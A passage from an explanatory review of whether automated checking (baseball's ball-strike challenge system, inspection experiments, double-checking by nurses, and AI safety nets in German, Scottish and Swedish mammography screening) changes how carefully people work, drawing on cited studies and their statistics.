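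Umpires also continued to call the largest strike zone at three balls and no strikes, and the smallest at two strikes and no balls. The zone shrank in both situations. With two strikes and no balls, umpires were already calling a smaller zone than the machine's, so shrinking it could take them further from the machine's ruling. This looks more like a general reluctance to call strikes than better judgement of each pitch.

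### The new definition of a strike

The league introduced challenges and the new strike zone in the same season. The rulebook zone was a three-dimensional space above home plate whose height depended on the batter's stance, whereas the machine uses a flat rectangle based on the batter's standing height. Lee and colleagues measured every season against that rectangle and adjusted for differences in the official zone. But every umpire got both changes at once, so the researchers had no comparison group and don't attribute the shift to review alone.

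For some batters, the top and bottom of the strike zone moved only slightly. In Defector's *What is a strike*, for example, the top of Bryce Harper's zone rose by about 0.3 inches compared with a pitch from 2022, and the bottom rose by about 0.2 inches. A higher bottom edge could help explain why umpires called fewer low strikes.

It cannot explain the large shift at the outside edge, since home plate is still 17 inches wide. The new shape might still account for part of the sideways change, because a flat rectangle excludes pitches that only clip the front or back of the plate. Lee and colleagues also cite *Inside Baseball*, a 2026 history of the system, which reports that the league adjusted the rectangle to resemble the zone umpires already called, after players found calls based on the three-dimensional zone unfamiliar.

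Umpires may also have moved towards the new zone simply because the league had adopted it. *Monitoring and Employee Shirking* (Bradbury, 2019) compared monitored and unmonitored umpires from a period when the league had installed an earlier tracking system in only some ballparks. Monitoring seemed to reduce shirking somewhat, but umpires also responded strongly to league instructions without it. That system graded umpires without correcting their calls, so it gave them a reason to be careful, and they could not rely on it to fix their mistakes.

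The change in how umpires treat star players is harder to attribute to the new zone's geometry. Before 2026, batters with several All-Star selections generally faced a smaller called zone than other batters. The gap narrowed in 2026, although the new rectangle does not depend on a player's reputation. A study of the 2004 to 2006 seasons found that umpires favoured pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, but less so in ballparks with electronic monitoring (University of Texas at Austin, 2007). The prospect of review may discourage favouritism, though a clearer standard could have the same effect.

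South Korea's top league automated all ball-strike calls in 2024. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, used more than a million pitches to separate the effects of removing human discretion from those of changing the zone's shape. Automation stopped the count from affecting calls and ended star batters' small advantage. It also removed the value of framing, a catcher's skill in receiving a pitch so that it looks like a strike. In the American system, umpires still make every initial call, so framing can work whenever nobody challenges.

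### Calls after a reversal

The definition of the zone doesn't change during a game, so comparing calls before and after a reversal avoids that problem. Lee and colleagues compared how umpires' calls changed after the machine overturned a call with how they changed after it upheld one. They analyzed 59,076 pitches, grouped by game and edge of the zone, with about eight pitches per group.

After the machine changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a larger zone at the same edge for the rest of the game (p = 0.014). The 95 per cent interval runs from about a fifth of the estimated shift to nearly twice its size. After the machine changed a strike to a ball, the estimated zone was smaller, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.145). The 95 per cent interval runs from about a third of the estimated shift in the opposite direction to more than twice the estimated shift. The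 researchers found no significant change at the other three edges and no consistent change in sharpness.

Part of the apparent response could come from how the comparison works. The model includes the reversed call among the pitches before the reversal. If that call was a strike wrongly called a ball, it makes the umpire's earlier zone look too small, especially when the group contains only eight pitches. Later calls would then seem to correct the mistake even if the umpire hadn't reacted. This effect would also appear only at the reviewed edge and in that game. Leaving out the reversed pitch would help test for this.

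Lee and colleagues then examined 25,938 pitches from the start of umpires' next games, before any new reversal. They found no sign of either shift (p = 0.996 after a ball became a strike, and p = 0.670 after a strike became a ball). The confidence intervals are wide enough to include a smaller lasting effect. The results also don't prove that the response faded, because the estimates for the two games may not differ significantly, even though only the first was significant.

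If the response is real, umpires adjusted briefly and at only one edge of the strike zone. This suggests that they were correcting their idea of where that edge was or, as may have happened in tennis, avoiding a repeat of the same embarrassment. Greater effort should have made their calls sharper, probably at more than one edge.

### Unequal pressure from the two teams

Umpires are more likely to face a challenge after wrongly calling a ball than after wrongly calling a strike, and the difference changes as teams lose their challenges. Almog and colleagues cite *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 paper by Michopoulos and colleagues, as showing that this difference can shift an umpire's threshold for calling a strike within a game. Tennis officials similarly changed which mistakes they made once players could challenge their calls.

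The formula for the average cost of a mistake shows why the direction of such a shift matters. In an invented example, either kind of uncorrected mistake costs the umpire w = 100. Review corrects half of wrongly called balls and a quarter of wrongly called strikes. Once the batting team runs out of challenges, all of its wrongly called strikes stand. The table shows the probability of a strike above which the umpire does best to call one. Without review, that threshold would be 50 per cent.

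| | Both teams can challenge | Only the fielding team can challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Umpire dislikes reversals (r = 200) | 45% | 40% |
| Umpire doesn't mind reversals (r = 0) | 60% | 67% |

When the batting team can no longer challenge, nobody can overturn a called strike. An umpire who dislikes reversals therefore becomes readier to call strikes. One who doesn't mind reversals becomes more reluctant, because a wrongly called strike will stand, while the catcher may still correct a wrongly called ball. The title *Avoiding Being Caught* suggests the first motive. If umpires do become readier to call strikes, r is above w, and their dislike of reversals also gives them a reason to take more care.

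Umpires called a smaller zone in 2026, but that change can't distinguish between two motives. An umpire with r = 0 needs stronger evidence to call a strike, so would call a smaller zone. An umpire who wanted to avoid reversals would do the same, because umpires had been calling a larger zone than the machine's and avoiding reversals meant calling fewer strikes outside the machine's zone.

Comparisons within a game can also mislead, because a team loses a challenge only when the umpire was right, so teams may run out sooner when the umpire is having a good game. Researchers would need to separate the umpire's accuracy that day from the effect of a team having no challenges left, for example by comparing the same umpire's calls for and against each team in that game.

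### Loss of skill under automation

An umpire who stops judging pitches may lose some of the skill, which is a different problem from effort crowd-out. Sungwoo Cho's *The Effect of Robot Assistance on Skills* (2024, revised in 2025) examines whether umpires' skills decline after they work with automated assistance.

Both problems can raise the initial error rate and reduce sharpness, but removing the machine should help tell them apart. If an umpire had only been saving effort, accuracy should recover quickly once every mistake counts again. If the umpire had lost skill, accuracy should stay low at first, despite a strong reason to do well, and recover with practice. A habit of inattention could also take time to break, so a slow recovery would not prove that the umpire had lost skill.

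The challenge system gives umpires much more practice than full automation would. They still judge about 146 reviewable pitches per game, and the machine rules on four or five of them. Their sharpness stayed on trend in 2026, so there is no sign of lost skill, though one season may be too short for a decline to appear. South Korean umpires no longer call balls and strikes. Any decline in their skill would affect results only if the equipment failed or the league went back to human calls.

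Experiments outside sport suggest that automated help can also hinder beginners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some software developers AI help while they learned an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without significantly improving efficiency on average. Because these developers were learning a new skill, they resemble new umpires more than experienced ones, who would be losing a skill they already had. New umpires would have fewer chances to learn if the minor leagues where they train stopped asking them to judge pitches.

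## Inspection experiments: working before or after another checker

Records from tennis and baseball show which calls officials got wrong, but not how closely they were watching. Psychologists who study inspection can measure attention more directly, because they record how long people search an image and which parts of it they look at. Most of their experiments pair a person with another person, but a few pair a person with a machine.

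Hospitals, airports and nuclear plants rely on double checks because they assume that two inspections catch more defects than one does. If each inspector finds 70 per cent of defects and their misses are unrelated, both miss 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3), so together they find 91 per cent. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, cites German safety rules that require two independent ultrasonic inspections of some nuclear components. She adds that plants apply the principle unevenly and that the two inspectors often know each other.

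The arithmetic fails if people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task alone, a tendency called social loafing. In early rope-pulling measurements that Bertović summarises, people lost 7 per cent of their potential pull in pairs, 15 per cent in threes and 51 per cent in groups of eight. Poor coordination could explain some of this, but later researchers also found a drop when people pulled alone and only believed that others were helping.

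Social loafing resembles the free riding in Varian's model, but it need not be calculated. People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner performs well, and when the two contributions duplicate each other. A weak partner can make some people work harder to make up for the shortfall. A second inspection makes the first inspector's work partly redundant, which encourages loafing, but the second inspector may also see how good that work was, which discourages it.

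### Whether the first checker eases off

Cymek and Manzey (2022) had participants do three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant. One task was to check the quality of chemicals, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. The second checker could see the first checker's verdicts in only one of the two experiments, and in that experiment the verdicts were highly reliable.

According to Dietlind Cymek's summary in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), first checkers showed no loss of effort in either experiment. Second checkers also kept up their effort when they could not see the earlier verdicts, but when they could, they checked much less and found fewer of the remaining defects than people working alone. They did not put the saved effort into the parallel task that was theirs alone. Pairs still found more defects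 than individuals in both experiments.

Cymek then ran two experiments with a single, harder task. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, distinguishing it from the letter F. A tenth of the images contained a target. Each image was blurred except inside a small rectangle that participants moved with the mouse. A coloured frame warned them when they averaged more than nine seconds per image.

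In the first experiment, with 60 people, inspectors could not see each other's marks. In the second, with 57 people, inspectors who checked second saw marks they believed a partner had made. Cymek had scripted these marks to be all correct for the first three quarters of the session and to omit all nine targets in the last quarter.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
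| **Marks hidden** | | | |
| Image area uncovered | 89% | 89% | 87% |
| Targets found, out of nine per quarter | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| **Marks visible** | | | |
| Image area uncovered | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of nine | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

First inspectors did at least as well as people working alone on every measure of search and detection in the table. With about 20 people per group, most of these differences could be due to chance, including the extra time first inspectors took when a partner would see their marks (p = 0.072).

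The data make a large fall in first inspectors' performance unlikely. Over the whole second experiment, first inspectors found an average of 4.4 targets per quarter, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. The reported test statistic implies a 95 per cent interval for the difference of roughly −0.3 to +2.0 targets.

Some of the extra detections may have come from a lower threshold for marking something as a target. When their marks were visible, first inspectors marked more real targets and raised more false alarms than people working alone, although neither difference was statistically significant. A first inspector whose partner can delete a wrong mark has less reason to hold back when in doubt. The extra search time suggests that greater effort may also have contributed.

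Bertović tested the effect of working before another checker on participants with more relevant backgrounds. The 29 participants, 23 of them trainees in materials testing, looked for 37 flaws in 20 ultrasonic images of a copper canister component. Each person did the task twice, once believing they worked alone and once believing somebody else would repeat it after them. Bertović had expected them to put in less effort when they believed somebody would follow them, but found that they put in the same effort both times.

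*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a less reassuring result from a trial of 41 two-hour simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs, with each member checking separately. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair.

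The table compares the detection rates with what two equally good nurses would achieve if their misses were unrelated.

| | Single check | Double check | Two unrelated checks, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-career nurses | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| Experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |

Experienced nurses came close to the calculated figure, while early-career nurses gained nothing from the second check. Some shortfall is normal even without social loafing, because two people tend to miss the same difficult errors. But this overlap can't explain why early-career nurses did worse as first checkers than when they checked alone.

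The evidence for loafing in this trial was lower detection rates, which distraction or deference to a colleague could also explain. Surprisingly, early-career nurses scored higher than experienced ones when checking alone. If that score was partly luck, their decline in pairs would look larger than it really was. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that first checkers always keep up their effort.

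### Looking without noticing

In the experiments where the second inspector saw earlier verdicts, that inspector was more likely to reduce effort. In the letter search, second inspectors who could see the marks spent significantly less time per image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone.

In the circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues, people inspected boards after a robot that seemed reliable. They found an average of 3.3 of the five defects the robot missed, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. The robot arm only mimicked inspection, and the researchers had scripted its marks.

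Mouse tracking helps explain the gap because it separates uncovering a defect from noticing it. The software would detect someone who left parts of the board covered or moved the sharp square faster, but not someone who uncovered everything while thinking about something else.

Average coverage stayed between 87.5 and 92 per cent in both groups throughout the session. If defects were evenly spread over the boards, even a difference in coverage as large as that whole range would account for only about 0.2 of the 0.9 missing defects. Most of the gap therefore probably came from defects that people uncovered but did not notice. Cymek and colleagues compare this to a study in which pilots looked at a cockpit display but did not realise the aircraft was in the wrong mode.

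Average coverage can't show whether the square passed over each missed defect. The statistical comparisons of area and time also left out the last quarter of the session, when the robot made its five mistakes. A record of where people pointed the square on those occasions would test the explanation more directly.

Besides shared responsibility, the gap may also reflect the low-prevalence effect, in which people are more likely to overlook things they rarely find. People working alone came across a defect on about a quarter of the boards, while those following the robot had seen 240 boards without an unmarked defect before its first miss. Even a fully motivated person might therefore have missed more defects after the robot.

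This limits what the experiment can show about automated review, where the person goes first. That person still sees every defect at its natural frequency and has no earlier marks to rely on. Their reason to relax is different, because they know only that a machine will check later.

### Individual feedback as a remedy

Social loafing also appears when people work side by side. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) gave 36 participants three control-room tasks, including supervision of an automated chemical process. Participants could verify each of 144 automated diagnoses by opening two sensor readings. Half did this alone. The others believed they shared the monitoring with a partner and that only the pair's combined result counted.

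People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while those sharing the task checked 85 each. Together, a pair covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. If each partner had checked as many diagnoses as a person working alone, and had independently chosen which ones to check, the pair would have covered about 137. The reduced effort therefore removed about half the expected gain.

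Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, added a group who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. People who shared the task without expecting feedback found 25 per cent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than individuals. Bertović describes an earlier experiment in which individual monitoring and feedback also reduced the loss from sharing a task.

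Participants expected the feedback only at the end, so it could not have helped them do the task better. Their performance seems to have improved because they knew somebody would be able to see their individual work. In the earlier model, this resembles raising r, the penalty for being overruled, without adding a fine.

Automated review can easily provide such feedback, since software can record whose decision it changed. But people miss this feedback if nobody tells them that the software corrected their mistakes. The first checkers in Cymek's letter search, however, kept up their effort even when they expected only the team's result to count. Feedback may therefore make less difference to a person who goes first than to two people monitoring at the same time.

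### When the later checker is a machine

No recent inspection experiment appears to have tested how people inspect when they know a machine will check their work afterwards. Conte and Jacobs (1997) came close in an older experiment, *Redundant systems influences on performance*. They asked students to find errors in transcripts, either alone or with another checker working before or after them. That checker was supposedly a fellow student, a faculty member, both together, or a computer.

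People working alone made fewer mistakes than people with a partner, according to Bertović's account of the results. Those with a partner did better when others could identify their contribution and worse when they thought the partner was reliable. These findings combine several arrangements, so they don't isolate the effect of a computer that checks last. Computers have also become far better at checking since 1997, which could make people more willing to rely on them.

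A more recent experiment had a machine judge people's work without correcting it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images. Half knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and half knew that a graduate student would. Each caption ranked in the top 30 per cent for its image earned $1. Captions competed only with others graded the same way, so workers who believed one kind of judge was more lenient had no reason to change their effort on that account.

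| | Human judge | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average caption length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |

Workers judged by ChatGPT spent roughly a sixth less time per character. Their captions were lower in quality than others of the same length by 12 to 21 per cent of a standard deviation, depending on the grading method. The quality was lower whether doctoral students or an AI model graded them. These workers also wrote more, so their captions were not necessarily worse overall.

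Use of outside tools, measured mainly by pasted text, nearly doubled when ChatGPT was the judge. This increase did not appear to explain the difference in quality, since captions written with help tended to be better, but it could explain some of the time saved, because pasting is faster than typing.

The caption experiment suggests that people may work more carefully for a human reviewer than for a machine, perhaps because they care more about a person's opinion. If so, first inspectors who kept up their effort with human partners may not do so when the second check is automated. But every worker in the caption experiment expected their work to be judged, so it can't show whether people work harder or less hard with a machine's check than with none. The machine also didn't correct the captions, so workers could not rely on it to fix their mistakes.

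Another reason for caution is that first inspectors in the letter search knew little about how good their partners were. People working alone found only about 40 per cent of the targets, so participants could reasonably expect a second person to miss many too. A machine known to catch 95 per cent of mistakes would give first inspectors much less reason to be careful, unless they strongly disliked being overruled.

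### Student samples and short sessions

Laboratory sessions may be too short for the full effect to develop. In the shared monitoring task, people working alone checked slightly more often over 48 minutes, while people sharing the task checked slightly less often. Linda Onnasch, a co-author of the circuit-board study, says in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* that motivation tends to drop much more in long, routine shifts with little monitoring and feedback. Cymek's letter search gives mixed support, since second inspectors who saw earlier marks worked at about the same speed throughout the session, while the other groups became faster.

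Participants also know that researchers are watching, which probably makes them more diligent than they would be at work. The letter search paid everyone €20 regardless of how many targets they found, so participants had little financial motivation for review to weaken. Workers who face blame for mistakes have more to gain from a later check, but they may also be more afraid of having their decisions reversed, so flat pay could hide either a drop or a rise in effort.

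The effect of using students is harder to predict. In the nursing trial, the loss occurred mostly among people early in their careers, so experiments on novices might overstate it for experienced staff. But Bertović's trainees showed no such loss, and none of these experiments followed inspectors as they gained experience.

In real workplaces, unlike in the laboratory, people can also save effort by skipping the check. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, reports that nurses carried out between 52 and 97 per cent of the double checks expected of them. Of three good-quality studies, only one found significantly fewer medication errors with double checking. By contrast, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), which used a simulation, found that two nurses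 detected more errors than one.

A field study of children's wards, *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020), found that most nurses complied with compulsory double checks but rarely made them independently. Double checks that weren't independent made little difference to the number or severity of errors. Errors were rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked voluntarily, but because they chose when to do so, the extra check may not have been the cause. Hiding the person's answer from the software keeps an automated check independent, but it doesn't stop the person from doing a quicker job because a check will follow.

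## Breast screening: software that checks the radiologist's reading

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer do much the same job as the inspectors in those experiments, since they look for something rare and easy to overlook. They examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the German screening programme, about 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. If a radiologist misses a cancer, doctors may diagnose it later, between two rounds of screening, and it is then called an interval cancer.

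### Computer-aided detection as a second reader

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. In the second-reader protocol, the radiologist first examines the images without any marks and reaches a conclusion. The software then displays its marks, and the radiologist rechecks those areas and may revise the reading. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration requires this order for digital mammograms. Radiologists must also keep any finding of their own that the software leaves unmarked.

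Under these rules, CAD can add a recall but is not supposed to cancel one, so it reduces the expected loss from overlooking a cancer and leaves the loss from a false alarm unchanged. Radiologists also revise their own readings, so the correction is fairly private and the penalty for being overruled, r, stays low. In the simple model, a radiologist in this position has less reason to search carefully the first time.

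Computer-aided detection (CAD) software dates from the 1990s. *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025) describes CAD's results as mixed, because the software raised many false alarms and did little to improve detection. One of the more favourable studies, by Freer and Ulissey, found that CAD increased the number of cancers detected by 19.5 per cent and the recall rate from 6.5 to 7.7 per cent. Radiologists rejected 97.4 per cent of the software's marks. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the radiologists found 41 of the 49 cancers themselves, while the software marked 40. The 19.5 per cent increase matches the rise from 41 cancers to 49.

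That figure uses the radiologists' own readings as the baseline, but they knew the software would mark the images afterwards. If they would have found 45 of the cancers without the software, the real gain would be four cancers, or 9 per cent. Freer and Ulissey's comparison cannot show whether this was the case.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) compares readings with and without the software. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally passed as normal, 31 of them from women who later developed an interval cancer. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1 per cent of readings with CAD and 32.2 per cent without it. They also recalled more of the women who had no cancer, 23.9 per cent with CAD and 16.9 per cent without it.

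By the signal detection formulas, radiologists' ability to distinguish mammograms with cancer from those without hardly changed (d′ was 0.50 without computer-aided detection and 0.51 with it), but their threshold for recalling a woman fell. The software marked something on 82 per cent of the cancer-free mammograms, so a mark gave the radiologist little information. The software seems to have made radiologists more willing to recall women in general.

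### Cancers that the software left unmarked

*The message matters* summarises experiments by Drew, Kunar and others in which CAD failed to mark some cancers. People using CAD missed more of these cancers than people searching without it. Correct marks reduced misses, so the effect of CAD depended on how often it was right.

Radiologists might miss cancers that the software leaves unmarked because they search less thoroughly when they expect help. They might also treat unmarked areas as safe, but that can cause misses only after they see the marks. If a radiologist finishes a full reading before seeing any marks and keeps every finding from it, the software can cause them to miss an unmarked cancer only by making that first reading poorer. More misses under these conditions would therefore be good evidence of effort crowd-out, whereas deference to the software could explain all the additional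 misses if the marks appear at the start.

Recall decisions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008) reports a strong link between marks and recalls, both for women with cancer and for a random sample of healthy women. Some of that link would exist even if readers ignored the marks, because the features that software marks often look suspicious to people too.

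### The safety net in German screening

Newer AI systems can interrupt much less often. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied one at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists.

Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. Radiologists could read with their usual software or with a viewer that included the AI. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI viewer.

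The viewer's "safety net" could activate only after a radiologist had read a scan as normal. If the AI rated the same scan as highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious region outlined. The radiologist could then accept or reject the suggestion.

| Stage | Women | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in the AI group | 260,739 | |
| AI score high enough for an alert | 3,959 | 1.5% |
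| Alert appeared after a normal reading | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Recalled for further tests | 541 | 50% |
| Diagnosed with cancer | 204 | 38% |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists rejected roughly half of the alerts, compared with 97 per cent of the marks in Freer and Ulissey's study. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts pointed to real cancers. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years, and until then the catch rate η is also unknown, because it depends on how many cancers went undetected.

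Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. This assumes that the other radiologist would not have flagged them, and that the radiologist who received the alert would have read the scan the same way without a safety net. If the prospect of an alert made radiologists less careful, they would have found some of the 204 cancers themselves without the safety net.

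### Effort on the first reading

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. These are final results, so they include the effects of the alerts, the other radiologist and the consensus conference.

Subtracting the 204 cancers, which make up 12 per cent of those found in the AI group, gives a rough estimate of the detection rate before the alerts. The adjusted rate would be about 5.9 per 1,000, still slightly above the control group's 5.7. If radiologists had relied heavily on the safety net, the rate before the alerts should have been well below the control group's. But the uncertainty in the published difference alone means that it could have been anywhere from about 5.2 to 6.6, so it remains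 possible that radiologists were moderately less careful.

Even this rough comparison is less reliable because the radiologists could choose which software to use. The AI sorted scans in advance and tagged those it found clearly unsuspicious as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist. Some read the tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did so for practical reasons. The AI viewer could not at first enlarge all four images of a scan at once, and it displayed colleagues' annotations poorly in the consensus conference.

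As a result, suspicious scans were more likely to end up in the control group. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and give more weight to comparable scans, taking into account the AI's tag and which radiologists did the reading. The raw recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group, but after the adjustment the AI group's rate was slightly lower than the control group's. A test with a fictitious intervention found no remaining bias on average (0.8 per cent), but the interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent, so a bias large enough to hide a modest change in effort is still possible.

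The tag also gave radiologists a clue about the likelihood of cancer before they began reading. In the AI group, they found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 tagged scans, or about 1 in 7,700, compared with 1 in 64 of the untagged scans. A missing tag was therefore a mild warning, and every scan that could later set off an alert was untagged. The extra care prompted by this warning could have hidden any loss of care caused by the safety net.

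Reading times do not separate the two effects. The median was 16 seconds for tagged scans, 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor a high AI score, and 99 seconds for scans in the safety-net category. Tagged scans were easier, so radiologists would probably have read them faster anyway. The 99 seconds probably include a second look after the alert. The researchers could not measure times in the control group.

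Radiologists may have been right to hurry through the tagged scans, because more care could have added very little. In a calculation that assumed nobody read these scans, the AI group's detection rate was still 16.7 per cent higher than the control group's, and its recall rate was 15 per cent lower. Eisemann and colleagues also note that the radiologists were still learning to use the system, so their habits may have changed since.

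### Checking after two radiologists have finished

Two other studies are closer to automated review because they kept the AI's answer hidden until the routine readings were complete. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI alongside normal double reading for 10,889 women in Aberdeen. If the AI recommended a recall and the radiologists had decided against it, two or three senior readers looked at the scan again.

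*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in western Germany in which every scan with the AI's highest risk score went to the consensus conference, whatever the two radiologists had decided. The table compares the extra work and the extra cancers found with those from the safety net.

| | Eisemann and colleagues | de Vries and colleagues | Lehnen and colleagues |
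|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks again | The same radiologist | Senior readers | Consensus conference |
| Extra looks, share of all women | 0.9% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Extra recalls | 541 | 55 | 149 |
| Extra cancers | 204 | 11 | 10 |
| Extra cancers per 1,000 women | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Extra cancers per 100 extra looks | 9.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The three systems added similar numbers of cancers per 1,000 women, but the safety net required far fewer extra looks. That advantage is partly due to timing, because the alert came after one radiologist's reading, and the other radiologist might have caught some of the cancers it found. In Aberdeen, senior readers spent 30 seconds or less on 63 per cent of the extra looks. More than half of the
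flags they rejected were in areas that had not changed since an earlier mammogram, which was their reason for rejecting them.

The Aberdeen study offers a hint about effort. In an earlier study at the same site, routine double reading detected 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 5.0 per cent of them. When the AI was checking, routine reading detected 9.7 per 1,000 and recalled 4.5 per cent. Crowd-out of effort should have lowered detection. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the readers may have performed better because they knew about the study. Dislike of being overruled could also have improved their performance.

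They also mention chance variation in how many women had cancer, and longer gaps between screenings after the pandemic, which give tumours more time to grow. With 106 cancers, the 95 per cent interval around 9.7 runs from about 8 to 12, so the increase in detection could be due to chance. The increase is weak evidence that readers worked harder, and somewhat better evidence that their standards did not fall sharply.

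The same study simulated 17 ways of using AI. In its main proposal, the AI replaces the second radiologist whenever it agrees with the first that a recall is unnecessary, and also flags suspicious scans at the end. This would have reduced the number of human readings by up to 31 per cent. The simulation reuses decisions from radiologists who knew that a colleague would also read every scan, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it cannot show how people would behave if a machine took the colleague's place.

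### The Swedish trial, with AI before and during the reading

A randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden gives stronger evidence on final results, but its AI assessed mammograms before radiologists read them, rather than after (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In one group, the AI assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two, depending on the risk, and helped them find suspicious areas while they read. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

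| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the difference in interval cancers is not. Unlike the older CAD readings, these results show better discrimination between scans with and without cancer, with d′ for the whole screening process rising from 2.81 to 3.03. Women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening, so radiologists could not steer difficult scans towards one group.

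An earlier analysis of the trial, which de Vries and colleagues cite, found that AI cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Total human effort fell because the organisers deliberately removed many second readings, yet screening improved. The trial does not show whether radiologists paid more or less attention to each scan they did read. The AI's guidance could have led them to relax, but knowing that no colleague would catch a mistake could have made those reading alone more careful.

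In another study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), radiologists checked an opinion that came from either an AI or a colleague. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a colleague. Even so, final accuracy was lower when the AI went first, before adjustment for differences between the first readers.

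### AI after a first reading compared with AI throughout

Brancato and colleagues come close to comparing the two orders on the same scans. In their study, 26 radiologists read 150 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer, and read them again at least 15 days later with the AI's marks and scores displayed throughout. The researchers then simulated an AI check after the reading by combining each radiologist's unaided answers with the AI's and counting a scan as suspicious if either had flagged it. The values of d′ in the table are calculated from the published averages.

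| Arrangement | Cancers detected | Healthy breasts correctly cleared | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.2% | 90.8% | 1.83 |
| AI alone | 83.3% | 89.3% | 2.21 |
| Radiologist with AI throughout | 84.5% | 91.8% | 2.41 |
| Two radiologists, either can flag (simulated) | 87.4% | 84.0% | 2.14 |
| Radiologist, then AI, either can flag (simulated) | 91.8% | 83.0% | 2.35 |

Adding the AI afterwards detected more cancers than showing it throughout, but it also raised false alarms from 8 to 17 per cent of healthy breasts. The two arrangements were nearly equally good at telling cancerous breasts from healthy ones, so most of the difference comes from the threshold for flagging a breast. Radiologists could dismiss some of the AI's false alarms, as they did in PRAIM, but they would probably dismiss some real cancers too.

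The simulation also leaves out any effect on effort. The radiologists did not expect a later check when they made their unaided readings, so the 91.8 per cent figure depends on the assumption that they would have searched just as carefully if they had known the AI would follow. Practice could account for part of the AI-supported session's advantage over unaided reading, because that session always came last.

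When radiologists revise a completed reading, they may have re-examined the images or simply deferred to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists reassessed their own readings with AI four weeks later. They cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI when they changed their classification, but mainly cited trust in the AI when only their confidence changed.

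Studies of reading time give mixed results, and most concern AI that is visible during the reading. In Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025) found average savings of 8 to 20 seconds per mammogram, with the largest among junior trainees. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found no significant difference in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) (30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without). For chest scans, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (2023) reports that several studies found reading faster, but performance slightly poorer, when marks were shown throughout rather than afterwards.

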